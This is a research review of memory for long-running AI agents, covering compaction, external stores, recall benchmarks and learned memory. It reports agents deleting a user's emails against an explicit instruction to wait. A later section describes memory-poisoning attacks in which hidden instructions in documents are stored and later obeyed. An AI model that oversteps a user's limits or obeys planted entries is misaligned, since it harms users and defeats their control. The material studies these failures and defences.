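The most serious objection to compaction is that an agent may lose the user's rules and still appear to work normally. Anand (2026) discusses this risk in *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, a guest article for VentureBeat published in September. He describes an imaginary agent that checks company data for days and forgets a rule on day nine, but he names no study. He also places the rules in the system prompt, which harnesses such as OpenCode restore after every compaction, so rules in the user's messages are at greater risk.

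*Governance Decay* (2026) and *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) study the problem directly. The second was motivated by an incident in February 2026, when an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. The harness then summarised the context at 100,000 tokens, and the user sent a message such as "continue". After that, the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the instruction was missing from the summary.

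In a larger test, the researchers inserted rules into long conversations and had several models summarise the conversations. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the rules. They kept about 90% in some contexts of 10,000 tokens, but the rate fell as contexts grew longer. They kept rules about how to work less often than rules about what to produce. Some of the conversations were artificial, with more than 100 separate chats joined together, so a summariser could reasonably have judged an early rule to be out of date. But the summaries also kept at most 28.6% of 126 rules from real software tasks.

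Salle and colleagues found a higher survival rate in 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, where the next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The summaries probably focus on what the model needs to continue, and it can continue without instructions about what not to do.

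Repeated summaries also lose more information. In an experiment where agents rebuilt programs, the task included three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. However, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the experiment does not show that forgetting the rules caused it.

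### Keeping rules outside the summary

Asking the summariser to preserve rules is not enough. OpenCode's prompt already asks for constraints that should persist, and the models still dropped them. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt written specifically to preserve rules. It helped, but the summaries still kept fewer than 40% of the rules in the ordinary chat conversations.

Their more successful remedy stores the rules separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and copies any rule into a list. After each compaction, the harness adds the list to the new context. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. The researchers then gave a model questions with two answers, one of which broke a rule. It chose the permitted answer about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction and 93% to 96% with the list. *Governance Decay* proposes a similar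 remedy called Constraint Pinning.

Such a list can miss rules in files, because the small model reads only what the user writes. It also needs updating when users change their minds, or an old rule may block something they have since allowed. In many agent tasks, the user writes so little that the harness could simply keep all of the user's messages word for word.

Storing the full history, as Scroll does, lets an agent recover a lost rule but does not ensure that it will look. In the coding example, an agent that has forgotten the rule about packages has no reason to search the log for it. The list avoids this problem because the harness shows it to the model every time.

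An agent may break a rule that is still in its context. When the user in the inbox experiment repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Anand recommends enforcing important rules in ordinary software outside the model. He does not test this, but an email tool that refused every deletion until the user approved it would have prevented all 13 violations. This approach would not help with a rule such as "explain each change before you make it", which software cannot easily check.

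## Memory stored outside the model

Compaction lets an agent continue a task, but the context still disappears when the session ends. External memory is information that the harness keeps in files or databases and copies back into the context when the agent needs it. If an agent's attempted repair broke a program on Friday, the agent can avoid trying the same repair on Monday if the harness recorded the failure and retrieves the record.

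### Write, manage and read

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, describes external memory as a loop of three operations: writing, managing and reading. If M is the store, x the latest input and g the goal, each step has two parts:

action = π(x, R(M, x), g)

new M = U(M, x, action, result)

R reads the relevant entries from the store, and the model, π, chooses an action. U then updates the store, which includes writing new entries and managing old ones.

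The main choice when saving to memory is whether to keep the raw record or something shorter. A raw record of Friday's work keeps every error message but may run to 100,000 tokens. A note such as "upgrading the payment library breaks the build" is easy to read, but whoever writes it has to guess what will matter later. The harness can save at fixed times, such as the end of each session, or the model can decide when to save and call a tool to do it. Some developers train models to make this decision well.

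Managing a memory store means merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting entries. A rule that deletes everything older than 90 days is predictable, but it would also delete the record of a patient's allergy. A store that never deletes anything accumulates entries that nearly match a query, which make the right one harder to find.

An agent can read stored memory before or during its work. *Memorix* (2026) describes how coding agents combine several methods. The harness inserts rule files, such as AGENTS.md, in full at the start. It lists saved skills only by name and description, and the agent opens one when it seems relevant. The agent reads ordinary files with its tools, and some systems also search a separate store.

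### Finding the right entry

Keyword search scores an entry by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In a simple version, a word that appears in n of N entries gets the weight ln(N/n). In a store of 10,000 entries, a word found in 10 of them gets about ten times the weight of one found in 5,000. BM25, the usual method, also adjusts for the length of the entry and for repeated words.

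Embedding search compares meanings. A separate model, the embedding model, turns each entry into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does the same with the query and ranks entries by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|),

where q and e are the lists for the query and the entry. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction.

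Suppose a user asks, "How long is my daily commute?", and the store contains two relevant-looking notes:

- A: "My sister's daily commute is an hour each way."
- B: "The drive to the office takes me 45 minutes."

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses lists of only two numbers: (0.9, 0.2) for the query, (0.8, 0.3) for A and (0.5, 0.7) for B. The query's similarity is 0.99 to A and 0.74 to B. A system that returns only the best match gives the model the sister's commute, so the user gets the wrong answer. Keyword search also ranks A higher, because A shares the words "daily" and "commute" with the question.

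A store with links between entries could avoid this error. It might link the user to an office, and the office to a 45-minute drive, so that a search starting from the user never reaches the sister. But whatever writes the notes has to link them correctly. An easier fix is to return ten notes and let the model choose.

*MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) reports a real case much like this one. The correct answer was 45 minutes each way, but a small embedding model retrieved a passage from another context that mentioned an hour. A larger embedding model found the right passage when the rest of the software was the same.

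### From MemGPT to files and graphs

MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, borrowed its design from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. The context window served as the fast memory, while a searchable record of past conversation and an archive with embedding search served as the disk. The model moved information between them by calling functions, such as one that added a line to its permanent notes. MemGPT has since become a product called Letta.

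Many current agents use plain text files, which are simpler. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent keeps one file for what has happened and another for what it has learned. After each reset, the harness inserts the full file of lessons but only a one-line summary of each event. People can read and correct such files, and according to the paper this will remain an advantage as windows grow. However, *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026) notes that very large collections need an index as well as simple text search.

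Structured stores do more processing before retrieval. Mem0 uses a language model to extract individual facts from conversations. Zep builds a graph of facts and records when each was true, so a new address can replace an old one without erasing it. According to *Agentic Context Management* (2026), MIRIX divides memory into six types and uses several agents to route information among these types.

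### Facts, events and procedures

Researchers use three terms from psychology to describe the contents of a memory store. Episodic memory records events, semantic memory records facts, and procedural memory records ways of doing things. Du gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. From these three events, a system could derive the fact that the user prefers dates written with the day before the month. A script that converts all the dates in a report would be a procedure.

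Saved facts and events make an agent better informed, but saved procedures could also make it more capable by reducing the number of steps it has to get right. Suppose a task has ten parts, each of which takes 40 steps to work out, and the agent is 99% reliable per step. If it cannot repair mistakes, its chance of getting all 400 steps right is 0.99^400 ≈ 2%. If it has saved a tested script for each part and needs only five steps to find and run each one, the task takes 50 steps and its chance of success rises to 0.99^50 ≈ 61%. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, similarly saved routines as program code once they had worked and combined them in later tasks.

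A lesson can prevent an error without saving any steps. For example, if an agent missed a product because the shop's search returned only the first 100 results, it could record "always request the next page". Preventing errors and saving steps both depend on the new task resembling the old one. *ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves the steps for booking a hotel when it should be booking a flight.

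Their experiments also compare methods of reusing experience. On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, a small model, SmolLM3-3B, succeeded 19% of the time without memory. It succeeded 36% of the time with ExpeL, which stores lessons from earlier attempts, and 40.5% with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable sequences of steps. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which updates the weights, raised success to 55% without external memory.

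Lessons were less useful in mathematics. ExpeL scored 38% on a set of competition problems, compared with 56% when the researchers prompted the model to reason step by step. Mathematics problems probably have less in common than household tasks, which repeat the same few routines. ActiveMem itself reached 73% on ALFWorld, but it also trains a controller by reinforcement learning, so stored experience cannot account for the whole score. It is also unclear how much a model far stronger than SmolLM3-3B would gain.

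### Tests of recall

LongMemEval, the most widely cited test of conversational memory, has 500 questions. In its standard version, each question comes with about 50 past chat sessions, or 115,000 tokens. Developers of memory systems now report scores above 90%. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6%, *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% with a model that runs on a local computer, and *EnSIMem* (2026) reports 92.8%, compared with 65.6% when the model is given the full history.

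Independent comparisons are much less favourable to elaborate memory systems. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them against plain retrieval, which cuts the raw history into pieces and searches them by embedding. The tests used the same embedding model throughout and gave the systems similar amounts of retrieved text. The table shows some of the results with GPT-5.6 Luna, in per cent. PersonaMem-v2 and MINT-Eval have more complex questions.

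| Method | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Plain retrieval, two rounds | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| A-Mem | 84.0 | 41.8 | 27.1 |
| Mem-T | 78.0 | 41.0 | 38.4 |
| PlugMem | 70.0 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| OpenViking | 63.0 | 38.2 | 24.2 |

No memory system beat plain retrieval on LongMemEval, with this model or with two smaller ones. On MINT-Eval, Mem-T and PlugMem did beat plain retrieval when used with GPT-5.6 Luna, but giving the model the full history worked best. Organising information in advance may therefore help with harder questions, though not enough here to beat a model that reads everything.

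He, Zhoubian and colleagues trace the losses to two causes. Some information disappears when the system writes its entries. PlugMem, for example, fully preserved only about 80% of a sample of facts. Other information survives but becomes harder to find, because the system splits it across entries, mixes it with unrelated material or rephrases it so that it no longer resembles the question.

*MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026), a small study of stronger models, found a similar pattern. It asked 152 questions about one long conversation. With Claude Opus 5.5, Mem0 and the full history both scored 95%, and Zep scored 87%. Pi, an open-source coding agent that searched the raw conversation file with ordinary tools, scored 99%. Most of its lead came from photo captions that the other methods did not receive. On the 88 questions that did not involve photos, Pi scored 100%, and Mem0 and the full history each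 scored 99%.

The costs differed more than the scores. Pi's run cost $6.95 and the full-history run cost $17.84, while building Mem0's store cost $25.88 before it answered any questions. Peng calculates that Mem0 would become cheaper than the full history after 596 questions about the same conversation.

Mem0 scored higher than the full history only with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. When GPT-4o-mini wrote Mem0's store and Claude Opus 5.5 read it, the score was 84% instead of 95%, because a better model cannot recover information that was left out of the store. The study covers one conversation and one run per method, so its smaller differences may be due to chance.

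### Why published scores disagree

A score on a memory test depends on several components besides the memory system. Wang showed this on 88 LongMemEval questions, where Mem0 scored 72.7% and plain retrieval scored 61.4%. Mem0 used embeddings from OpenAI, while plain retrieval used a small embedding model. When Wang switched plain retrieval to an OpenAI embedding model, its score rose to 73.9%, which showed that Mem0's lead had come from the embedding model. Mem0 also made more than 1,000 calls to a language model to build each memory store, while plain retrieval made none.

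Scores also depend on the model that answers the questions. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 65.6% on LongMemEval with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one point lower than the same model scored with the full history. The tests ran with the model's written reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the gap between this score and the 90% scores reported elsewhere.

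*Agent Zero Memory* argues that its memory system explains its result, because eight different models all scored between 92.2% and 95.6% with it. This is some evidence for the claim, but plain retrieval already reaches 90% with a strong model. A fair test would run both methods with the same model, embeddings and grader.

Independent tests can also put vendors at a disadvantage. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) introduced MemoryAgentBench, in which a system receives long texts piece by piece and then answers questions. The benchmark tests whether the system can find facts, learn from examples, understand a whole text and replace outdated information. With GPT-4o-mini answering, keyword search scored 41.5% overall, and giving the model as much recent text as its window could hold scored 42.3%. MemGPT scored 28.3%, Zep 24.0%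 and Mem0 21.1%.

To save money, however, Hu and colleagues gave Mem0 and Zep text in pieces of 4,096 tokens, whereas keyword search received pieces of 512 tokens on several tasks. In their own experiments, smaller pieces improved the retrieval of facts. A stronger answering model also raised MIRIX's score from 26.2% to 37.7%. The low scores therefore reflect cheap configurations with an old model more than what these products can do now.

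### Tests in which later work depends on earlier work

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use information from earlier sessions, not just answer questions about it. It has 701 tasks, each spanning several sessions. An agent might buy a television in one session and a matching wall mount in another. He, Wang and colleagues ran the same small GPT-5 model with the full history, with memory systems and with plain retrieval. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The last column, calculated for this report, weights each domain by its number of tasks.

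| Method | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics | Average of domains | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 | 5 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 | 7 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| ReasoningBank | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 35 | 12 | 5 |
| Keyword search | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 | 11 |
| Embedding search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

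On the published average, every dedicated memory system does worse than the full history. That average gives 20 physics problems the same weight as 221 web-search tasks. If every task counts equally, agents using Mem0 complete almost twice as many tasks as agents using the full history, and agents using simple search, the simplest kind of external memory, do slightly better still. Nearly all of the gain comes from the web-search tasks, where the records averaged 122,000 tokens. This is some of the clearest evidence that external memory helps agents finish long tasks.

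ReasoningBank, which stores lessons instead of facts, did no better than the full history. In one search for a Ghanaian doctor, it retrieved advice such as "Leverage Specialized Academic and Historical Databases", which is too general to help much. Khanal and colleagues also found no benefit from an automatic scratchpad.

Two tasks show how retrieval can help or hurt. In a shopping task, the agent had bought a compact soundbar, which required a wall mount with a movable arm. Keyword search returned the compatibility rules but not the purchase, so the agent bought a flat mount. With the full history, it chose correctly. In a travel task, the agent had to match the price of another traveller's lunch. It overlooked that price in 20,000 characters of history but used it correctly when Letta supplied a 3,000-character summary.

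He, Wang and colleagues also approximated a perfect memory by giving the model the correct results of earlier sub-tasks and short descriptions of how to reach them. Success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics and from 6% to 11% in web search, but only from 0% to 5% in travel planning and from 1% to about 3% in shopping. Most failures therefore had a cause other than missing information, at least for this small model. The argument for memory also assumes that the agent can use the information it is given, and this agent often could not.

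### Stale, false and planted entries

External memory is useful because it outlasts the context, but this also means that errors persist. If an agent wrongly records that a customer has cancelled an order, every later session may act on that error, and the records from those sessions may then seem to confirm it. Du points out that a single bad entry can affect many later steps.

MemoryAgentBench tests how systems handle stale entries, which were once true but no longer are. It presents numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, with instructions to trust the higher number. When a question required combining several facts in 262,000 tokens of text, no method scored above 28%. Such questions were solvable with less text, since o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 80% with 6,000 tokens of facts but 14% with 32,000. Dating each fact, as Zep does, is a sensible remedy in principle,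 but on simpler questions about a single fact Zep scored only 7%, compared with 48% for keyword search.

Attackers can also plant entries in memory without having access to the store. *MemoryDojo* (2026) studies agents that read a document or message containing hidden instructions. The harness saves the session to memory, including those instructions, and later sessions retrieve them even after the original document is gone. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents do better on long tasks when they write to memory and retrieve from it more readily, but that this also gives attackers more ways to plant text.

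The size of the danger is hard to judge. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an attack that planted its entries more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim 70% of the time, but under idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that many earlier studies assume access a real attacker would not have. Some studies report how often an agent obeys an entry once it is stored, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this is not the success rate of the whole attack. If an agent stores 30% of planted instructions and obeys 60% of those, the attack works 18% of the time.

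Existing defences are only partly effective. Checking entries before storing them catches direct falsehoods, but *MemPoison* (2026), which tested 1,227 cases on three memory designs, found these checks much weaker against subtler attacks, such as entries that are harmless until a certain situation arises. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tried scoring entries for trustworthiness, giving older entries less weight and filtering out suspicious patterns. A strict trust threshold could block every entry, while a loose one missed subtle attacks.

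Recording the source of each entry would at least let a person trace a false entry and remove everything derived from it, but the agent could still act on it in the meantime.

### Whether longer windows make external memory unnecessary

Longer context windows have made it much less necessary to condense a history that fits inside them. Claude Opus 5.5 answered as accurately from the full conversation as from the facts Mem0 extracted, and using the full conversation cost less for up to several hundred questions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored higher on MINT-Eval when it read the full history than with any other method, but the two Qwen models in the same study did not.

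Longer context windows do not remove the need for storage outside the model, because even a system that reads the full history every time has to keep that history somewhere between sessions. Many histories are also too long to fit in a window. Epoch AI estimates that a year of one person's reading and thinking comes to about 35 million tokens, which would fill 35 of today's largest common windows. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), which tests whether memory turns agents into experienced users of particular websites and software, includes histories of more than 100 million tokens. Its developers improved on standard retrieval by using a coding agent that searches files.

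Selective reading uses fewer tokens even when the whole history fits in the context window. In Peng's study, Pi read about 10,000 tokens per question and the full-history method read 28,900, with almost identical accuracy on questions without photos. The gap would widen as the history grew, since a search need not read more of a longer file. Larger windows also help search, because a system that can return 50 passages is less likely to miss the relevant one.

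## Memory learned inside the model

A note in an external store helps an agent only after the harness has found it and copied it into the context, where it takes up tokens like any other text. Learned memory skips both steps because it is stored in the model's weights or internal state, which influence later predictions directly.

A model can hold such memory in three ways. A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with every token. Some experimental models train on text as they read it, changing part of their own weights. Developers can also keep training a model after its release, so that new information outlasts the conversation it came from. Chen and colleagues' catalogue of research on long tasks has no separate label for information stored in weights, which suggests that few agents use it so far.

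### A state of fixed size

The simplest recurrent layer of this kind is called linear attention. It stores the keys and values of all tokens in one table, M:

M after token t = M after token t − 1 + kᵀv.

Here k and v are the token's key and value, written as rows of numbers, and kᵀv is the table made by multiplying every entry of k by every entry of v. The layer reads from M by multiplying a query by it, so it no longer needs the token itself.

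This rule only adds, so old and new associations accumulate in the same cells until the table returns a mixture of them. Later designs, such as the Gated DeltaNet layers in the Qwen hybrids, remove some of what is stored before adding more.

### Learning while reading

Google researchers took this further by replacing the table with a small neural network that keeps training while the model reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, give the following rule for each token:

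M_t = (1 − α) × M_(t−1) + S_t

S_t = η × S_(t−1) − θ × ∇ℓ

ℓ = |M_(t−1)(k) − v|²

The symbols have these meanings:

- M_t stands for the weights of the memory network after token t, and M(k) is the value the network returns for the key k.
- ℓ is the loss, the squared distance between the value the memory returns and the token's actual value v.
- ∇ℓ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. Subtracting it reduces the loss.
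- θ is the size of the learning step.
- S_t is the change made at token t, and η is the share of the previous change that carries over.
- α is the share of the old memory that fades.

The model computes α, η and θ from the text, and it learns to do this during ordinary training. A token that the memory predicts badly has a large gradient, so it changes the memory more.

Suppose the memory has two weights, both starting at 0. It multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the key and returns the sum. The gradient is then 2 × (returned value − v) × k. Let α be 0.1, η 0.5 and θ 0.25.

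1. The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value 4. The memory returns 0, so the gradient is 2 × (0 − 4) × (1, 0) = (−8, 0). The change is −0.25 × (−8, 0) = (2, 0), and the memory becomes (2, 0). It now returns 2 for this key, halfway to the correct value.
2. The second token has the key (0, 1) and the value 2. The memory again returns 0, so the gradient is (0, −4). The change is 0.5 × (2, 0) − 0.25 × (0, −4) = (1, 1), and the memory becomes 0.9 × (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (2.8, 1).

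The value for the first key rose from 2 to 2.8 during the second step. Fading subtracted 0.2, and the carried-over part of the first change added 1.

Processing the millionth token would take the same few multiplications as processing the second, because the memory would still have two weights and the model never goes back to earlier tokens. Full attention would have to compare the millionth token with all 999,999 before it.

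A memory of fixed size cannot store everything exactly. Suppose a third token has the key (1, 1) and the value 0. If the memory returned exactly 4 and 2 for the first two keys, it would return 4 + 2 = 6 for the third, and no choice of two weights gives all three values correctly. Real memory networks are far larger and can do more than add, but any fixed-size memory has a similar limit. A state of N bits can take at most 2^N different forms, so if there are more possible texts than that, some of them leave the model in the same state and it cannot distinguish them.

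### What Titans showed

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni trained models with 170 million to 760 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 15 or 30 billion tokens. They tried three ways of combining the memory with ordinary attention over a limited stretch of text. At the largest size, the two best versions averaged 52.5% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a standard transformer (a model built on full attention) and 51.4% for the best competing hybrid. Those tests use short texts, so they are a weak measure of memory.

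The needle tests are more relevant. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the version that feeds retrieved memories into attention found between 95% and 98% of the needles, depending on the type of needle. Mamba 2, a recurrent model with a simpler state, found at most 5%. Forgetting improved the memory module's accuracy on long texts, which fell from 92.7% to 85.6% when Behrouz and colleagues removed the fading term.

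The paper's best-known claim is that Titans works with more than 2 million tokens. The evidence comes from BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts through very long documents, where a small Titans model beat GPT-4. However, the researchers had trained their model for the task, and GPT-4 presumably had not been. A model can also learn which kinds of sentences matter for BABILong's questions and ignore the rest. An agent can't do this when it doesn't yet know what information it will need.

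*Titans Revisited* (2025) reimplemented the design and confirmed that the memory recovers some of what a model loses when it processes a text in pieces. But updating the memory did not produce meaningful learning when the rest of the model was frozen. This is a problem for adding such a memory to an existing model without retraining it.

### Training on the context itself

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the keys and values from the learning rule. Their model uses attention only over the most recent 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one ordinary training step on its errors in predicting them. The step changes one set of weights in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second set that never changes, to protect what the model learned before release.

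In earlier attempts at this idea, researchers trained a model normally and updated its weights only during use. Tandon and colleagues also simulate the updates during training, and look for starting weights that work well after them. This made a large difference in a toy model without attention, which takes only the current token as input. Updating an ordinarily trained version barely improved its predictions, while the version trained for updating predicted almost as well as a model with full attention on texts of 128 tokens.

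The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens and tested on books in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The new method benefited from longer contexts as much as full attention did, and it processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast. Hybrids built on Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the context grew.

Part of this success does not come from memory, because the method predicted better than full attention from the first tokens, before it had made any updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights are easier to get right, since they only need to suit the next 1,000 tokens. The advantage over full attention shrinks towards the end of a long context, where memory should matter most.

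The method failed on needle tests. The table shows the share of needles found in the easiest version and the share of the text that fits in the 8,000-token attention window.

| Length of text | Text within the window | Learning while reading | Window alone | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 26% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
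| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 7% | 99% |

The model found the needle about as often as it would if it could see only the window. Its updated weights apparently held nothing usable about a sentence once it had left the window.

The learning rule is a more likely explanation than lack of room. In the 760-million-parameter version, the updates can change 88 million weights. At 16 bits each, that is 1.4 billion bits, enough in principle to store about 85 million tokens of random text from a vocabulary of 100,000. But an update that averages over 1,000 tokens strengthens whatever helps predict the rest of the text, such as a book's style and characters. A single irrelevant sentence contributes almost nothing to that average, even if it is an instruction telling an agent not to touch the payments tables.

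These results also make the Titans figures harder to interpret. Tandon and colleagues tested a close relative of Titans that also learns to link keys to values, and it found only 34% to 43% of the needles at 16,000 tokens. This model lacked some of Titans' features and was trained differently, so the result isn't a failed replication. But it does show that one such design succeeding is weak evidence that a similar one will.

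### Forgetting what the model already knew

Both kinds of memory normally disappear with the context, because the model starts each new text from its original weights. To learn something permanently, a model has to keep the changed weights, and this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys abilities the model already had. Because the same weights serve many purposes, a change that helps a model recall a new fact can disturb its grammar, arithmetic or recall of thousands of older facts, and nothing in the new training data corrects the damage.

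In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens. They taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and its score on questions from a different collection fell by 89%.

The older remedies all have drawbacks. Replay mixes old training data with the new, but the amount of old data needed grows as the model learns more. Other methods penalise changes to weights that seem important for earlier tasks. LoRA, a popular technique, freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, which limits the damage to earlier learning but also limits how much the model can learn. In the trivia experiment, training with LoRA still reduced the score on the other questions by 71%.

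Sparse memory fine-tuning changes far fewer weights at a time. The researchers replaced part of one layer with a pool of 1 million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. Training then updates the 500 slots with the highest scores on

score = (share of the current uses that go to this slot) × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1)),

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that appears in all of them scores ln(1) = 0 and stays as it is, since it probably does something general such as handling grammar. A slot that appears in only 9 has its share multiplied by ln(1001/10) ≈ 4.6.

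With this method, the model learned at least as much about the new facts, and its score on the other questions fell by only 11%. That is a large improvement, but losing 11% for 1,000 facts is still a lot for an assistant meant to learn every day. If every further 1,000 facts caused the same proportional loss, the model would keep 0.89^10 ≈ 31% of its original score after 10,000. The loss might level off instead, but the experiment was too short to show whether it would. The experiment also tested recall of trivia, which is quite different from learning how a company wants its reports written.

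*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), the most direct recent successor, adds memory layers to models that have already been trained, and again finds that they learn quickly and forget little. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned less in the same tests and became severely worse at school mathematics problems. Converting an existing model is useful because few developers would retrain a large one from scratch just to add a memory layer.

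In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) try to limit forgetting by updating different parts of a model at different rates. Their design, Hope, passes each token through a self-modifying version of Titans and then through a chain of blocks, each updating its weights at its own interval. If one block updates every 1,000 tokens and another every 100,000, after a million tokens the fast block has changed 1,000 times and the slow one 10 times. Information overwritten in the fast block may survive in the slow one, and the design lets it return to the fast block. On three text-classification tests in which new categories kept arriving, Hope was more accurate than other continual-learning methods and than a model that only had the examples in its context.

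### A trained cache

It is also possible to train a memory without touching the model at all. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replace the key-value cache of a long document with a much smaller one whose numbers come from training:

1. The software cuts the document into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. The model reads a piece and holds a conversation with itself about it, asking a question and answering it.
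3. Training adjusts the small cache until the model, with only this cache, predicts the conversation in the same way as it did with the piece in view. The model's own weights stay frozen.

The invented conversations are essential. When the researchers instead trained a cache to predict the document itself, the model could recite it almost perfectly but answered other questions about it badly.

In tests, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters performed as well with the trained caches as they did when reading the full document. The caches used 38.6 times less memory on average, which let a server produce 26 times as much output. One cache held a 484,000-token grammar book for a model with a 128,000-token window. With this cache, the model translated from Kalamang, a language with little written material, about as well as it did when it read a 60,000-token selection made by hand.

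Forgetting is barely a problem, because the cache can be unloaded. Even with a large cache, the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed at about 54%, but it fell from 54.7% to 45.3% when Eyuboglu and colleagues stored the same material in LoRA weights.

Training one cache took about half an hour on eight H100 processors, or roughly $15 at the rental price Belcak and colleagues used. That is cheap for a legal archive that many people will query, but a trained cache doesn't suit an agent's own history, which changes with every step.

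### Use in products

Fixed-size states are now used in widely used models. Besides the Qwen hybrids, Tandon and colleagues point to Nemotron-H, which contains Mamba 2 layers, and Kimi Linear, which contains a relative of Gated DeltaNet. Updating such a state is close to learning while reading, because if the memory network in a method like Titans is a single linear layer, its training step becomes the DeltaNet update. In that narrow sense, some products already learn as they read. But they combine these layers with full attention, which handles exact recall, and the state lasts no longer than the context.

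No company appears to have publicly documented using the stronger forms in a leading general-purpose product. In these forms, a full network trains on the user's text or keeps what it learned for the next session. The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic document for agents, such as compaction, work with text. A company could be using something else without announcing it.

Developers have practical reasons to hold back. Tandon and colleagues' method takes 3.4 times as long to train as full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length at which they do most of their training. Every conversation also needs its own copy of the changed weights, so a server cannot share one set among all its users. The saving in memory has also become less attractive. In 16-bit numbers, the 88 million changeable weights of the 760-million-parameter model take up 176 MB. The main cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,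 a far larger model, needs only 114 MB for 128,000 tokens and keeps an entry for every part of the text.

None of the experiments above measured whether an agent with learned memory finishes longer tasks. They tested prediction, recall, translation and classification, mostly with models hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones.

### The dispute over continual learning

How much this matters for long tasks depends on whether a model that can't learn from experience can still do a whole job. The best-known argument that it can't is a June 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner". He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He compares current models to a series of saxophone students, and says nobody would learn the instrument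 if each student got one attempt and was then replaced by a beginner who had only the teacher's notes on what went wrong.

He drew partly on his experience of building tools for his podcast, where models did passable work but did not improve with feedback as a human assistant would. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do. In a follow-up that December, he expected AI companies to release partial versions within a year and thought that human-level learning might take another five to ten. Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in an interview with Patel in October 2025. He named the lack of continual learning as one of several reasons why agents could not yet work as employees do, and expected fixing them all to take about a decade.

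More systematic evidence also supports them. METR's comparison of outside contractors with a project's own maintainers suggests how much familiarity with a job helps. METR bases its time horizons on how long newcomers take, so a long horizon doesn't show that a system could replace someone with years of experience. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that a small model did better on household tasks after reinforcement learning had changed its weights than when it could only consult stored routines.

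Epoch AI takes the other side, defining continual learning as the ability to keep acting on new knowledge, wherever the system stores it. By that definition, a model that rereads its past work would qualify. Karpathy has also sketched how this might work, so he is hard to assign to one side. Text summaries tend to lose the tacit knowledge of how to do a job. To preserve it, Epoch AI would keep far more of the original record and let the model look for connections in recent work when it is idle.

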